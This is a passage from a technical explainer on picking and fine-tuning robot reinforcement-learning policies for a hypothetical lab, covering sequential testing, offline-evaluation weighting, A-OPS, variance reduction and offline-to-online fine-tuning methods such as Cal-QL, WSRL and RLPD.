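The dip got deeper when Jackson and colleagues tested more policies, since a larger pool holds more distractors that can score well by luck. They conclude that a team should limit the number of policies it tunes over according to how many trials it has. That is good advice for a plan that picks the leader after a single pass. Sequential halving is less vulnerable to lucky distractors, because in the early rounds a good policy only has to finish in the better half. Suppose the lab's 16 candidates are eight steady policies and eight distractors. After five trials, each distractor has a 19 per cent chance of averaging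 above 80. Some will get through, but all eight would have to average above 80 to push out every steady policy, and that almost never happens.

If the lab plots each trial's stored return as well as computing the average, it can easily spot a candidate with a few excellent runs and many falls, and give that candidate extra trials before trusting its score.

### Stopping early with a sequential test

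Engineers often watch results come in and stop when the new policy seems to be ahead. This makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because the test assumes that the number of trials was fixed beforehand. If two policies are equally good and engineers run a test at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches, they will declare a difference about 14 per cent of the time. Checking after every trial raises that rate further.

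Small samples are misleading even without peeking. *Physical AI* notes that the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent over 20 trials may be only sampling noise. If two policies both have a true success rate of 65 per cent and each runs 20 trials, their results will differ by at least two successes in about 60 per cent of comparisons.

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trial while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen level. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one, called STEP, for trials that either succeed or fail. The team sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-alarm rate. Before the first trial, STEP computes whether to stop or continue at each possible pair of success counts. It spreads the permitted false alarms evenly over the trials, so stopping early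 uses only a small part of the allowance.

In tests on a real two-armed robot, an early checkpoint of a towel-folding policy succeeded 56 per cent of the time and a late one 92 per cent, over 50 trials each. STEP would have identified the better checkpoint after 19 trials of each. Raising the maximum from 50 trials to 500 would have added only four trials of each.

Two policies that put a carrot on a plate had much closer success rates, at 68 and 76 per cent over 100 trials each, and neither STEP nor the rival tests could determine which was better. The researchers calculate that if those were the true success rates, a team would need to allow for about 500 trials of each policy to be confident of the difference. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two older sequential tests.

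The lab's robot produces returns, not successes, so STEP does not apply directly. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, cover that case with a test called N-SCORE, which accepts any score with known limits. Rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, run the new and the old policy once each, and call their scores *r₁* and *r₀*. The test keeps a running number *X* that starts at 1 and changes after every pair of trials:

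$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big).$$

The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, comes from the earlier trials. The lab stops testing and accepts the new policy as better when *X* reaches 20, which limits the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent.

*X* is like a gambler's money, and ξ is the share staked on the new policy beating the old one. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, however often they check. If the new policy always scored 0.8 and the old one 0.5, then with ξ = 0.5 each pair would multiply *X* by 1.15 and the test would end after 22 pairs.

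The N-SCORE test compared policies trained with PPO and DDPG on standard simulated robots, with up to 1,000 trials per policy. It told them apart after 8 trials of each policy on the cheetah, 12 on the hopper, 22 on the two-legged walker and 267 on the inverted pendulum. In another comparison, both policies earned the maximum in every trial, and the test correctly never declared a winner.

Finer scores also reduced the number of trials needed. On real manipulation tasks, the researchers compared pass-or-fail results with partial credit for the six to eight steps of each task. In an apple-cutting task, no pass-or-fail test reached a decision within 50 trials of each policy, but a test using partial credit reached one after 29. Across the five hardware tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit used 286 trials instead of the 500 a fixed plan would have used.

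Most of the savings come when the gap between policies is large. For the lab's pair of policies 10 points apart, with a standard deviation of 30 on a scale of 100, N-SCORE would typically need more than 100 trials of each. The earlier figure of 49 trials each gives the better policy a 95 per cent chance of having the higher average, which is an easier standard to meet than a statistically significant difference. With 49 trials each, a conventional one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect the gap only half the time.

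The lab also doesn't need proof to choose between its own candidates. It has to install something, and if two finalists are too close to separate after 75 trials each, installing either sacrifices little performance. A sequential test is more useful for deciding whether to replace the old controller, because a false alarm would mean giving up one that works. Testing all 16 candidates against the old controller would require raising the threshold from 20 to 320 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, so it is better to choose one candidate first and test only that one, on fresh trials.

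## Combining offline estimates with online tests

Once testing starts, the lab has two estimates of each candidate's return, one from running FQE on the log and one from averaging a few trials. Sequential halving uses only the trial average. Both estimates are noisy, and a weighted average of them is more accurate than either.

### Weighting the two estimates

Suppose FQE puts a candidate at 60 with a typical error of 20 points, and four trials of it average 40. If single returns have a standard deviation of 30, that average has an error of 30/√4 = 15. The best weight for each source is its precision, one divided by its squared error:

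$$\hat V = \frac{60/20^2 + 40/15^2}{1/20^2 + 1/15^2} = 47.2, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/20^2 + 1/15^2}} = 12.0 .$$

The same calculation gives the number of trials that the offline estimate replaces. With an FQE error of 20 and trial noise of 30, the estimate has the same weight as 30²/20² = 2.25 extra trials with a mean return of 60, and (4 × 40 + 2.25 × 60)/6.25 is again 47.2. Across 16 candidates, the estimates replace 36 trials, about a ninth of the lab's budget of 320. They would replace 144 trials if FQE's error were 10, and only 9 if it were 40.

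This holds only if FQE's errors average zero and are independent across policies. If FQE scored every candidate 30 points too high, the combined score would be about 11 points too high after four trials and 3 points too high after 20, so the least-tested candidates would look best. Errors shared by all the policies from one algorithm are worse, because they can raise the whole group in the ranking.

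The lab can check both conditions with the first round of halving, in which every candidate gets five trials. It estimates the shared bias as the average gap between the FQE estimates and the trial averages, then subtracts it. Suppose the remaining gaps have a standard deviation of 24. Trial noise contributes a standard deviation of 30/√5 ≈ 13.4, which leaves √(24² − 13.4²) ≈ 20 for FQE. This figure is rough because it comes from only sixteen gaps.

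Adding offline estimates to the online tests helps modestly. In the earlier pool, where one candidate is 10 points better than 15 equal ones, the first cut drops the best candidate 24 per cent of the time. If the lab adds FQE estimates that are each as informative as 2.25 trials, this rate falls to about 20 per cent.

### Letting one trial inform several policies

A trial of one policy also provides information about policies that behave like it. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen et al., 2021) uses this information in a method called A-OPS. The method models the unknown values of all *K* candidates with a Gaussian process, which here is a joint normal distribution with a common mean $m_0$ and a covariance for every pair of policies. A high covariance means that if one policy turns out better than expected, the other probably will too.

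1. Take 1,000 random states from the log and ask every policy what it would do in each. The distance $\bar d_{ij}$ between policies *i* and *j* is the average distance between their actions.
2. Turn distances into covariances with the kernel $K_{ij} = \sigma_k^2 \exp(-\bar d_{ij}/\ell)$. The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades.
3. Combine each policy's OPE estimate $\rho_k$ with its $n_k$ returns, which average $\bar r_k$, by the same precision weighting as before:

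$$y_k = \frac{\sigma_r^2\,\rho_k + n_k\,\sigma_\rho^2\,\bar r_k}{\sigma_r^2 + n_k\,\sigma_\rho^2}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\sigma_r^2\,\sigma_\rho^2}{\sigma_r^2 + n_k\,\sigma_\rho^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_\rho$ is the typical error of the OPE estimates, $\sigma_r$ is the noise of a single return, and $\lambda_k$ is the squared error of the combined score $y_k$.

4. Spread this evidence across similar policies. With Λ the diagonal matrix of the λ's, the updated means and covariances are

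$$\mathbf m = m_0\mathbf 1 + K(K+\Lambda)^{-1}(\mathbf y - m_0\mathbf 1), \qquad \Sigma = K - K(K+\Lambda)^{-1}K .$$

5. Run one episode of the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, $m_k + c\sqrt{\Sigma_{kk}}$, and return to step 3. When the budget runs out, choose the policy with the highest mean $m_k$.

In the first example, $y_k$ is 47.2 and $\lambda_k$ is 12² = 144. Step 4 then pulls the 47.2 toward the results of similar policies.

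An invented example illustrates steps 4 and 5. It leaves out the OPE estimates and assumes that, before any trial, each policy has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The lab runs policy A four times and gets an average of 80. Policy B acts much like A (correlation 0.8), but policy C does not (0.1).

| Policy | Trials | Updated mean | Standard deviation | Bound, c = 1 | Bound, c = 2 | Bound, c = 5 |
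|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 69.2 | 12.0 | 81.2 | 93.2 | 129.2 |
| B | 0 | 65.4 | 15.4 | 80.7 | 96.1 | 142.2 |
| C | 0 | 51.9 | 19.9 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 151.6 |

B's estimate has risen by 15 points without any trials of B. The exploration constant *c* determines whether the next trial goes to A, B or C. Konyushkova and colleagues used *c* = 5, and found no difference in performance for values between 1 and 7 and slightly worse performance above 7.

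That tolerance is reassuring because Sharma and Suggala (2025) prove, in *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits*, that no tuning method for ordinary UCB can match the best constant on every problem. They suggest learning the constant from logs of earlier, similar selection problems, and extend the approach to the noise parameter of Gaussian-process UCB. However, their method aims to reduce the reward lost during the trials, while the lab cares only about the final choice.

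A-OPS also has to learn $m_0$, ℓ and the three variances. It sets them to their most probable values given the data and some weak priors, and refits them after every episode. Fitting them is hard with no data, but the OPE estimates also help here. If policies that act alike have similar estimates, the fit can find a sensible length-scale before the first trial. Without OPE, the researchers had to run five randomly chosen policies first.

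### Results with about 100 episodes

Konyushkova and colleagues tested A-OPS on nine simulated control tasks, four manipulation tasks with a simulated robot arm and three Atari games. In each experiment, they drew candidate policies at random, 50 for a control task and 200 for a manipulation task or a game. They repeated each experiment 100 times. They used FQE for the offline estimates and scaled regret by the gap between the best and worst policies for the task.

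Within the budgets tested, trying every policy equally often did worse than choosing the policy with the highest FQE estimate without any trials. A-OPS soon beat both. On the manipulation tasks, it cut FQE's regret by more than half in fewer than 100 episodes, while the same method without the FQE estimates still had higher regret than FQE at that point.

The noise-to-error ratio of 2.25 helps explain why equal testing did so badly. At that ratio, online testing beats the offline estimate only once each candidate has had more than 2.25 episodes, or more than 450 episodes in total for 200 candidates. One hundred episodes give each candidate an average of only half an episode. For the lab's 16 candidates, the threshold is 36 episodes in total. Consistent with this, Bozkurt and colleagues found that equal testing beat picking by OPE when 16 policies shared 160,000 or 320,000 transitions, which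 is 10 or 20 full-length episodes each.

The researchers also removed the parts of A-OPS one at a time. The kernel improved the results in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. UCB without a kernel or OPE estimates started badly, because it had to run all 200 policies once before it could compare them.

The kernel matters most in large pools. When the number of manipulation candidates rose from 25 to 200, A-OPS did almost as well as before because the new policies mostly resembled old ones, while equal testing did much worse. With 25 candidates, though, equal testing came close to A-OPS after 100 episodes, and the lab has fewer candidates and three times as many trials. Precision weighting inside sequential halving therefore probably captures most of the benefit for the lab's 16 policies. A-OPS would be worth the trouble if the lab kept all 160 checkpoints, with two trials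 for each.

The averages don't show that trials were unnecessary in some cases. On two of the four manipulation tasks, FQE was so accurate that A-OPS approached its regret but did not beat it. The first few A-OPS choices can be worse than FQE's, because the kernel smooths an accurate estimate toward those of neighbouring policies. A-OPS has no rule for when to stop testing.

### Tests on a real robot

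Konyushkova and colleagues then used 36 policies trained to stack objects with a real robot arm, drawing 20 of them for each experiment. One evaluation consisted of one stacking attempt with each of five groups of objects. FQE ranked these policies very well, with a correlation of 0.84 between its estimates and the true returns, and A-OPS needed somewhat under 200 evaluations to reach a lower regret than FQE. That is up to 1,000 stacking attempts, so a lab with 320 attempts and an equally good offline ranking might do as well by deploying the top-ranked policy.

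The second test on the arm needed less interaction. The researchers took 69 checkpoints from the training run of the best policy, predicted the value of each checkpoint from the results for the 36 policies, and ran only the five most promising. All five scored higher than the previous best, by 1.55 to 4.95 per cent.

The gains are small and may be partly luck. If all six policies were equally good and equally well tested, the previous best would still come last one time in six. But the search needed no trials of the other 64 checkpoints, so a lab that has already tested its main candidates could add it as a last step with little extra testing.

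### When the offline estimates or the kernel mislead

An offline estimate can be worse than none if it gets too much weight. Suppose policy A is worth 70 and B is worth 40, but FQE gives 60 for A and 90 for B, and the lab assumes an error of 20 for both estimates. After one trial of each policy, averages of the trial results alone rank A first 76 per cent of the time, while averages that include the FQE estimates do so only 19 per cent of the time. After four trials of each, the figures are 92 and 73 per cent.

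Konyushkova and colleagues started A-OPS from eight kinds of OPE estimate, with 50 episodes on the control tasks. A-OPS always improved on the estimates it started from. However, some of them, including importance sampling, were so poor that they could rank the policies backwards, and the researchers concluded that ignoring such estimates could give better results. Refitting the error variance $\sigma_\rho^2$ reduces the weight on bad estimates, but only after enough trials have shown that they are bad.

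The model also assumes that OPE errors are independent, which is doubtful for policies the kernel treats as similar. Two policies that act alike go outside the logged data in the same places, so FQE will tend to make the same mistake about both. If two nearly identical policies each have an estimate with a standard error of 20, the model gives their combined estimate a standard error of 20/√2 ≈ 14, when the real one may still be 20.

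An offline check may miss problems with a policy if the robot has changed since the log was recorded. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) screens a set of policies with doubly robust estimates, then runs them in a simulation that matches the process behind the log. Because of this match, the paper describes the simulated stage as evidence of best-case transfer. The simulated results may therefore not carry over to a robot whose motors have worn since the log was recorded.

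The kernel assumes that policies with similar actions have similar values, which can be false for walking. Two policies might agree in 99 per cent of logged states and differ sharply in the other 1 per cent, where the robot is about to fall. Their average distance is tiny, even though only one policy recovers. Like the distance from the logged actions, the distance between policies covers only states in the log. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest, as future work, measuring similarity on the most informative states. They chose the kernel using three of the nine control tasks on which they report results, but they didn't use the manipulation tasks or the games to choose it.

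The opposite error is harmless. If two different gaits happen to be equally good, the model just learns nothing about one from the other.

*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to learned models of the environment. Its method, BOMS, starts with 150 models and trains a policy only for each model it decides to test, so it needs at most 20 policies. BOMS treats two models as similar if they predict similar next states and rewards. On nine simulated walking and running datasets, its average regret was 27.7 after five rounds of five episodes and 15.7 after 20 rounds, on a scale where 100 means a return of zero. Picking by FQE gave a regret of 42.2, and picking the model with the lowest prediction error gave 46.5.

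BOMS does not use FQE as a starting point, which hurt its results on one dataset, the two-legged walker with medium and expert data. After 100 episodes, BOMS still had a regret of 74.3 there, while FQE alone had 19.4. Comparing the models over 5 or 20 predicted steps instead of one slowed BOMS down, probably because the prediction errors compound.

### Policies that trigger a safety stop

A-OPS has no safety rule of its own. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a controller on the hardware ends dangerous episodes early. The resulting low return lowers the estimate for that policy and, through the kernel, the estimates for similar policies.

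This works only if stopping early reduces the return. A walking robot that earns points at every step gets a lower return if it is stopped early. But if the task is to reach a door quickly and the reward is −1 per step, a policy that the controller stops after 50 steps scores −50, while one that arrives safely after 400 steps scores −400. The method would then favour the dangerous policy, so the lab has to add a penalty for a stop that is larger than any negative reward the policy avoids by stopping early. If a backup controller takes over instead of ending the episode, the rewards it earns should not count toward the candidate's return.

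In the experiments, A-OPS seldom ran bad policies. It gave the worst tenth of the candidates 1.3 per cent of its episodes on the control tasks, 0.17 per cent on manipulation and 1.4 per cent on Atari, while equal testing gave them 10 to 12 per cent. These are averages over pools where FQE was usually informative, and UCB by design favours policies whose values are uncertain. Where one bad episode could break the robot, the lab needs to exclude risky policies before the trial, for example any whose pessimistic estimate is too low. For this purpose, Konyushkova and colleagues point to constrained versions of Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes A-OPS.

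### Using the log to reduce the noise in a trial

The log can also make the trials more precise. One way is to run a slightly different policy from the one under test and reweight the results. In the earlier one-step example, the candidate picks an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 6 with probability 0.1, so its true value is 9.6, and direct trials have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the lab instead picks the first action with probability 0.9375, importance sampling turns a reward of 10 into (0.9/0.9375) × 10 = 9.6 and a reward of 6 into (0.1/0.0625) × 6 = 9.6, so every trial gives the true value.

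However, the lab needs to know the rewards to find the right probabilities. In *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) run FQE on the log, once for the candidate's return and again for its squared return, and raise the probability of actions after which the squared return tends to be large. Errors in FQE make the trials noisier but leave the average correct. To match the accuracy of 100 ordinary episodes, their method needed 81 on a simulated four-legged ant, 70 on a walker, 54 on a hopper and 35 on an inverted pendulum.

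Two later papers refine the method. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, also subtract a value estimate, as doubly robust estimation does, and prove that this lowers the variance further. A test policy designed in a simulator may give noisy results on a real system that behaves differently, so Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, train the test policy against the worst plausible version of the simulator.

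The method doesn't help if the candidate is deterministic, because it can only shift probability among actions the candidate might take, and a deterministic policy has one action per state. Many policies that output continuous torques are run deterministically after training, so the noise in the lab's trials would come mainly from the starting position and the floor. Reweighting also puts a new policy on the robot, which may need its own safety approval.

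Reusing one candidate's trials to evaluate another requires similar care. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that pooling data from several policies can make an estimate worse, and reweights the data first. A-OPS avoids the problem by using only each trial's total return. The A-OPS paper leaves open whether feeding the new transitions back into FQE would be worth the extra computation.

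A second way suits deterministic policies, because it removes noise that comes from the starting conditions. Let *f(s)* be any prediction of the return from starting position *s*. The lab averages *f* over *m* starting positions, which needs no trials, and adds the average error of *f* on its *n* real trials:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(s_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(G_i - f(s_i)\big).$$

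Suppose a policy returns 80 from easy starts and 40 from hard ones, and the two are equally common, so its value is 60. By chance, seven of ten trials begin from easy starts, and the average return is 68. FQE predicts 130 for easy starts and 90 for hard ones, both 50 too high. Its average prediction over all starts is 110, and the trial returns are on average 50 below its predictions, so the corrected estimate is exactly 60. A bias of 50 would have spoiled a precision-weighted estimate, but here it cancels because only the predicted difference between easy and hard starts matters.

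*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains the predictor on tests of earlier policies and on simulations. For a driving policy with 200 tests of its own and 1,000 of each of five earlier versions, this cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4 per cent. The method also reduced the variance for a real block-stacking arm, using 100 real attempts, 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy, and 200 photographs of starting layouts that the arm never attempted. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same kind of correction but needs some trials run from matching conditions in both the simulator and the real world.

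If the lab got the same 38.4 per cent reduction, the number of trials per policy needed to separate two candidates 10 points apart would fall from 49 to about 30. The starting positions have to match those the robot will meet after deployment, and the trials used for the correction must not also train the predictor. An FQE function fitted to the old log meets the second condition. If the robot always starts from the same pose, *f* is a constant and the method saves no trials.

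## Fine-tuning one candidate and what can go wrong

Testing can only identify the best policy the lab already has. To get a better one, the lab has to use some of its trials for training, usually starting from one of its 16 pretrained policies. The result is hard to predict. The policy often gets worse before it improves, and sometimes it never recovers.

### One round of fine-tuning

The lab starts from the candidate's policy and critic, and each round has four steps.

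1. Collect: run the current policy with some random noise added to its actions, so that the robot tries things it otherwise wouldn't, and store every transition.
2. Update: train the critic on the stored transitions and shift the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates.
3. Test: run the new policy without the noise and average its returns.
4. Save: keep a checkpoint of the policy and critic, with its test score.

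Only collecting and testing use trials. With ten trials for each per round, the budget covers the 16 rounds worked out earlier. Updating takes only computing time, so the lab can train several times on each new transition. Published methods make from one to 20 updates per transition. More updates let the policy learn more from each trial, but the critic can overfit to the few transitions it has.

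The tests take half the budget, but a ten-trial average still has an error of about 9.5 points, so one round's score is too noisy to detect a 5-point improvement in the policy.

If the budget is counted in episodes, falls also reduce the data collected, because a walk that ends after 300 steps yields less than a third as much as a full episode. With less data to learn from, the policy recovers more slowly from a drop in performance.

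### Why performance often falls first

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the drop for its method, HiP3, which fine-tunes a pool of five policies and chooses one at every control step. In 24 runs on a simulated cheetah and hopper, the median run needed 12,000 steps to get back to its starting score, and the slowest needed 38,000. That would be 12 to 38 of the lab's trials if each lasted 1,000 steps, or 40 to 127 if the robot fell after 300 steps in every trial.

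Other algorithms can take far longer. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), fine-tuning with IQL lowered performance in most of the simulated robot environments. On the hopper, the policy's performance dropped sharply, recovered later and ended above its starting level only after the researchers extended the run to a million steps, about three times the lab's whole budget.

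Much of the drop comes from the critic. A conservative method such as CQL can leave the critic's value estimates for the policy's own actions far too low. Suppose the policy's usual action in some state is worth 80, but the critic estimates 30. If the robot explores another action worth 50, the new data raise that action's estimate to about 50, so the next update moves the policy toward the worse action. The policy stays worse until the critic corrects its estimate for the first action.

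Nakamoto and colleagues saw this on a simulated pick-and-place task. The critic's average estimate jumped when fine-tuning began, and the success rate recovered while the estimates were reaching the right scale.

A related problem appears when the algorithm trains only on new data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call it a downward spiral. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a step and γ is 0.99, so a policy that never falls has a value of 100. The new trials bring the robot into situations missing from the log, where the critic pessimistically estimates the value from the next step onward at 50. The training target is then 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so the critic learns to value a good action at about half its true value. That error passes back to earlier states. If the algorithm also keeps penalising unfamiliar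 actions, the estimates fall further. Meanwhile, the critic's fit to the old data gets worse because the training batches no longer include that data.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish "unlearning", a drop in performance from which the policy may recover, from "forgetting", in which early updates do so much damage that recovery is nearly impossible. When fine-tuned on a simulated kitchen task without the old data, CQL and IQL fell to a success rate near zero and stayed there. Cal-QL fell and recovered, but struggled to exceed its starting level.

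Exploration noise also lowers returns, so the lab should judge the policy only by tests without it. The drop appears in those tests too, so exploration isn't the only cause. Zhou and colleagues think some unlearning may be unavoidable where a small change in action determines success or failure.

### Preventing the drop or shortening it

Cal-QL changes the offline training so that the critic's estimates start on a sensible scale. CQL adds this penalty to the critic's loss:

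$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

Minimising it pushes down the estimates for the policy's actions and pushes up those for logged actions. Cal-QL replaces the first term with

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big],$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of the behaviour policy from state *s*. The lab can estimate it from the rewards that followed that state in the log. Once an estimate falls below $V^\mu(s)$, the maximum is a constant, and the penalty no longer pushes the estimate down.

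In the earlier example, suppose the behaviour policy earns 60 from that state. The estimate for the usual action then stays near 60 or above, so the new action, worth 50, no longer looks better. An action worth 65 would still look better, although the usual action is worth 80. The worse the behaviour policy, the weaker this protection, so a log from a poor controller provides little.

In Nakamoto and colleagues' experiments on 11 simulated tasks, fine-tuning raised the average score from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL, from 42 to 71 with CQL and from 50 to 69 with IQL. Cal-QL's advantage was largest when the log covered a narrow range of behaviour. With a varied log, CQL's value estimates were already on about the right scale, and CQL and Cal-QL did equally well.

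Zhou and colleagues change how fine-tuning starts and keep the offline training the same. Their method, WSRL, first runs the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without updating it. These transitions give the critic data from the situations the policy reaches. WSRL then discards the offline data and switches to an ordinary online algorithm with ten critics, four updates per transition and no pessimism. On seven simulated tasks, it beat every other method that worked without the offline data. Without the warm-up, learning was worse or much more erratic in three environments.

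WSRL was also tested on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, about 8,000 steps in all, the arm succeeded in 20 of 20. If the two policies were equally good, all seven failures would come from the pretrained one less than 1 per cent of the time. An earlier method with access to the same log succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts after 50 minutes. These results come from only one task, though.

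For the lab, a 5,000-step warm-up is five full walks. The policy doesn't change during the warm-up, so if the lab runs it the same way as in deployment, those walks also count as tests of the starting policy.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD, a method that skips pretraining. It starts with random networks and fills every training batch half from the log and half from new trials. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic, limits the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions. RLPD also uses a large group of critics and many updates per transition. On some benchmarks it scored up to 2.5 times as high as earlier methods.

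If the lab used RLPD, it would not need to choose among its 16 policies, because RLPD uses none of them. But the robot would begin with random movements and fall in many of its early trials.

*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second critic for the online phase. A new critic with random weights would disrupt the policy at first, so the method trains it on the log and a small batch of new data before fine-tuning starts.

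### Which remedy fits which candidate

The published comparisons contradict each other. WSRL beats RLPD by a wide margin on one simulated maze, while RLPD beats WSRL by a wide margin on a task in which a robot hand moves a ball. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by comparing the value of the pretrained policy, $v_0$, with the average return in the log, $v_{\text{log}}$. They name three regimes:

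- Superior: the policy is better than the log, so fine-tuning should protect the policy, for example with a warm-up.
- Inferior: the policy is worse than the log, so fine-tuning should keep using the old data.
- Comparable: the two are about equal, and either approach should work.

The reasoning starts from an identity. Let *P* be the larger of $v_0$ and $v_{\text{log}}$, and let $v_n$ be the policy's value after *n* updates. Then

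$$\max_n v_n = P + \underbrace{\left(\min_n v_n - P\right)}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{\left(\max_n v_n - \min_n v_n\right)}_{\text{plasticity}} .$$

If the log averages 40 and the policy starts at 60, falls to 35 and then reaches 75, then stability is −25, plasticity is 40, and 60 − 25 + 40 = 75. This identity is true by definition, but the claim that the stronger of the two sources is the one to protect needs evidence.

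Li and colleagues tested this on 21 logs from simulated walking, mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen. They pretrained three policies on each log, one each with Cal-QL, ReBRAC and behaviour cloning, which gave 63 settings. They put a setting in the comparable regime if a statistical test showed the two values to be within 5 points, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Then they fine-tuned for 500,000 steps with methods that protect the policy and methods that reuse the log, and compared the best of each kind.

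The regime correctly predicted the outcome in 45 of the 63 settings, and the opposite outcome occurred in three. It was right in 24 of 32 superior settings and 19 of 23 inferior ones, but in only 2 of 8 comparable ones, where the differences were mostly small. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 settings. The 5-point margin made little difference, since predicting from which value was higher gave 46 correct predictions and five opposite ones.

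The table gives the average difference, in points, between the best policy reached during fine-tuning and *P*.

| Fine-tuning method | Superior, 50,000 steps | Superior, 500,000 steps | Inferior, 50,000 steps | Inferior, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | +17 | +43 | −47 | −22 |
| Warm-up, then new data only | +17 | +47 | −46 | −18 |
| New data with the offline penalties | +13 | +32 | −51 | −39 |
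| Half old data | +16 | +42 | −40 | +2 |
| Half old data, networks reset | −3 | +40 | −42 | +10 |
| Half old data with the offline penalties | +13 | +27 | −37 | −17 |

In the superior regime, the warm-up beat the offline penalties in 27 of 32 settings. The penalties did better only where the policy was already close to optimal. But at 50,000 steps, the warm-up was on average no better than simply training on new data.

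In the inferior regime, resetting the networks to random weights, which makes the method close to RLPD, worked best in the long run. But after 50,000 steps, no method had on average produced a policy as good as the log, so a lab in that position with a small budget is better off keeping its old controller. Standard deviations across settings range from 12 to 49 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

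The lab can compute the log's average return without any trials, but it has to run a candidate to learn its value. The critic's estimates are a poor substitute for running it. When Li and colleagues classified settings by those estimates instead of real returns, accuracy fell from 71 to 51 per cent, and the share of opposite outcomes rose from 5 to 30 per cent.

The regime depends on the candidate policy as well as the log. On a kitchen log with an average score of 59, the trained Cal-QL policy scored 76 and the ReBRAC policy scored 13, so the Cal-QL policy needs a warm-up and the ReBRAC policy needs the old data. For walking, hopping and running robots, Cal-QL and ReBRAC policies were in the superior regime in 22 of 24 cases. The lab should therefore expect most of its policies to need a warm-up, and should check this against the test scores.

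### Does the value before fine-tuning predict the value after?

Nakamoto and colleagues' results suggest that the policy with the best score before fine-tuning often doesn't have the best score afterwards, so a lab that tests its candidates and fine-tunes only the winner may miss a better one. They published scores before and after fine-tuning for seven pretrained methods on their 11 tasks, though not for every method on every task. The method with the best starting score also had the best final score on only one task. Fine-tuning the best starter on each task, averaging over ties, would have given a mean final score of 56, compared with 91 for the best finisher on each task.

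Part of that gap comes from the fine-tuning algorithm. Two of the seven methods pretrain with CQL and start at the same average score of 42. The one that continues with CQL ends at 71, while the one that switches to an ordinary online algorithm without a warm-up ends at 29. You also can't tell from a starting score how a critic's miscalibrated estimates will affect the policy. Nakamoto and colleagues mention earlier studies in which policies from stronger offline methods tended to fine-tune worse.

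The length of the run also matters, because the starting value is a better guide when the budget is short. In Li and colleagues' superior regime, fine-tuning after a warm-up added 17 points in 50,000 steps (standard deviation 12) and 47 points in 500,000 steps (standard deviation 26). Suppose two candidates start at 60 and 40, and their gains are independent draws from a normal distribution with these means and standard deviations. The weaker one overtakes the stronger about 12 per cent of the time in the short run and 29 per cent in the long run. These estimates are rough, because the spread includes differences between tasks and a policy near the maximum can't gain 47 points.

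Bozkurt and colleagues found that runs with the same algorithm and settings could improve, stall or get worse depending on the random seed.

The ranking of policies can also reverse when the real environment differs from the one in the log. HiP3 fine-tuned an optimistic and a pessimistic policy from each of four pools for 100,000 steps. When the environment matched the log, the pessimistic policies finished higher in all four pools, averaging 86 against 57. With higher gravity and friction, added noise and a changed reward, the optimistic policies finished higher in all four, averaging 68 against 34. If the lab's robot has worn motors or a new floor, a ranking from the log may favour the wrong kind of policy.

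HiP3 itself fine-tunes the five most promising policies out of 100. Choosing those five by running one trial of each policy gave an average final score of 82 on four tasks, and choosing them by FQE gave 78. The 100,000-step budget did not include the trials, which took up to 50,000 steps. FQE therefore needed far fewer steps to choose the policies, but without a random choice for comparison, these results don't show how much either ranking helped.

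The lab should therefore use the test scores to rule out hopeless candidates, and treat them as weaker evidence about which of the good ones to train.

### When the policy cannot change during the trials

Some teams can't update a policy as results come in. A hospital may approve one treatment policy for a clinical trial, and any change would need a new approval. Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues study this constraint in *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their setting, a team uses the log to choose one policy for collecting data, runs it unchanged for a fixed number of trials, and then trains the final policy offline on the old and new data. The aim is to improve as much as possible on a reference policy, such as the best pretrained candidate.

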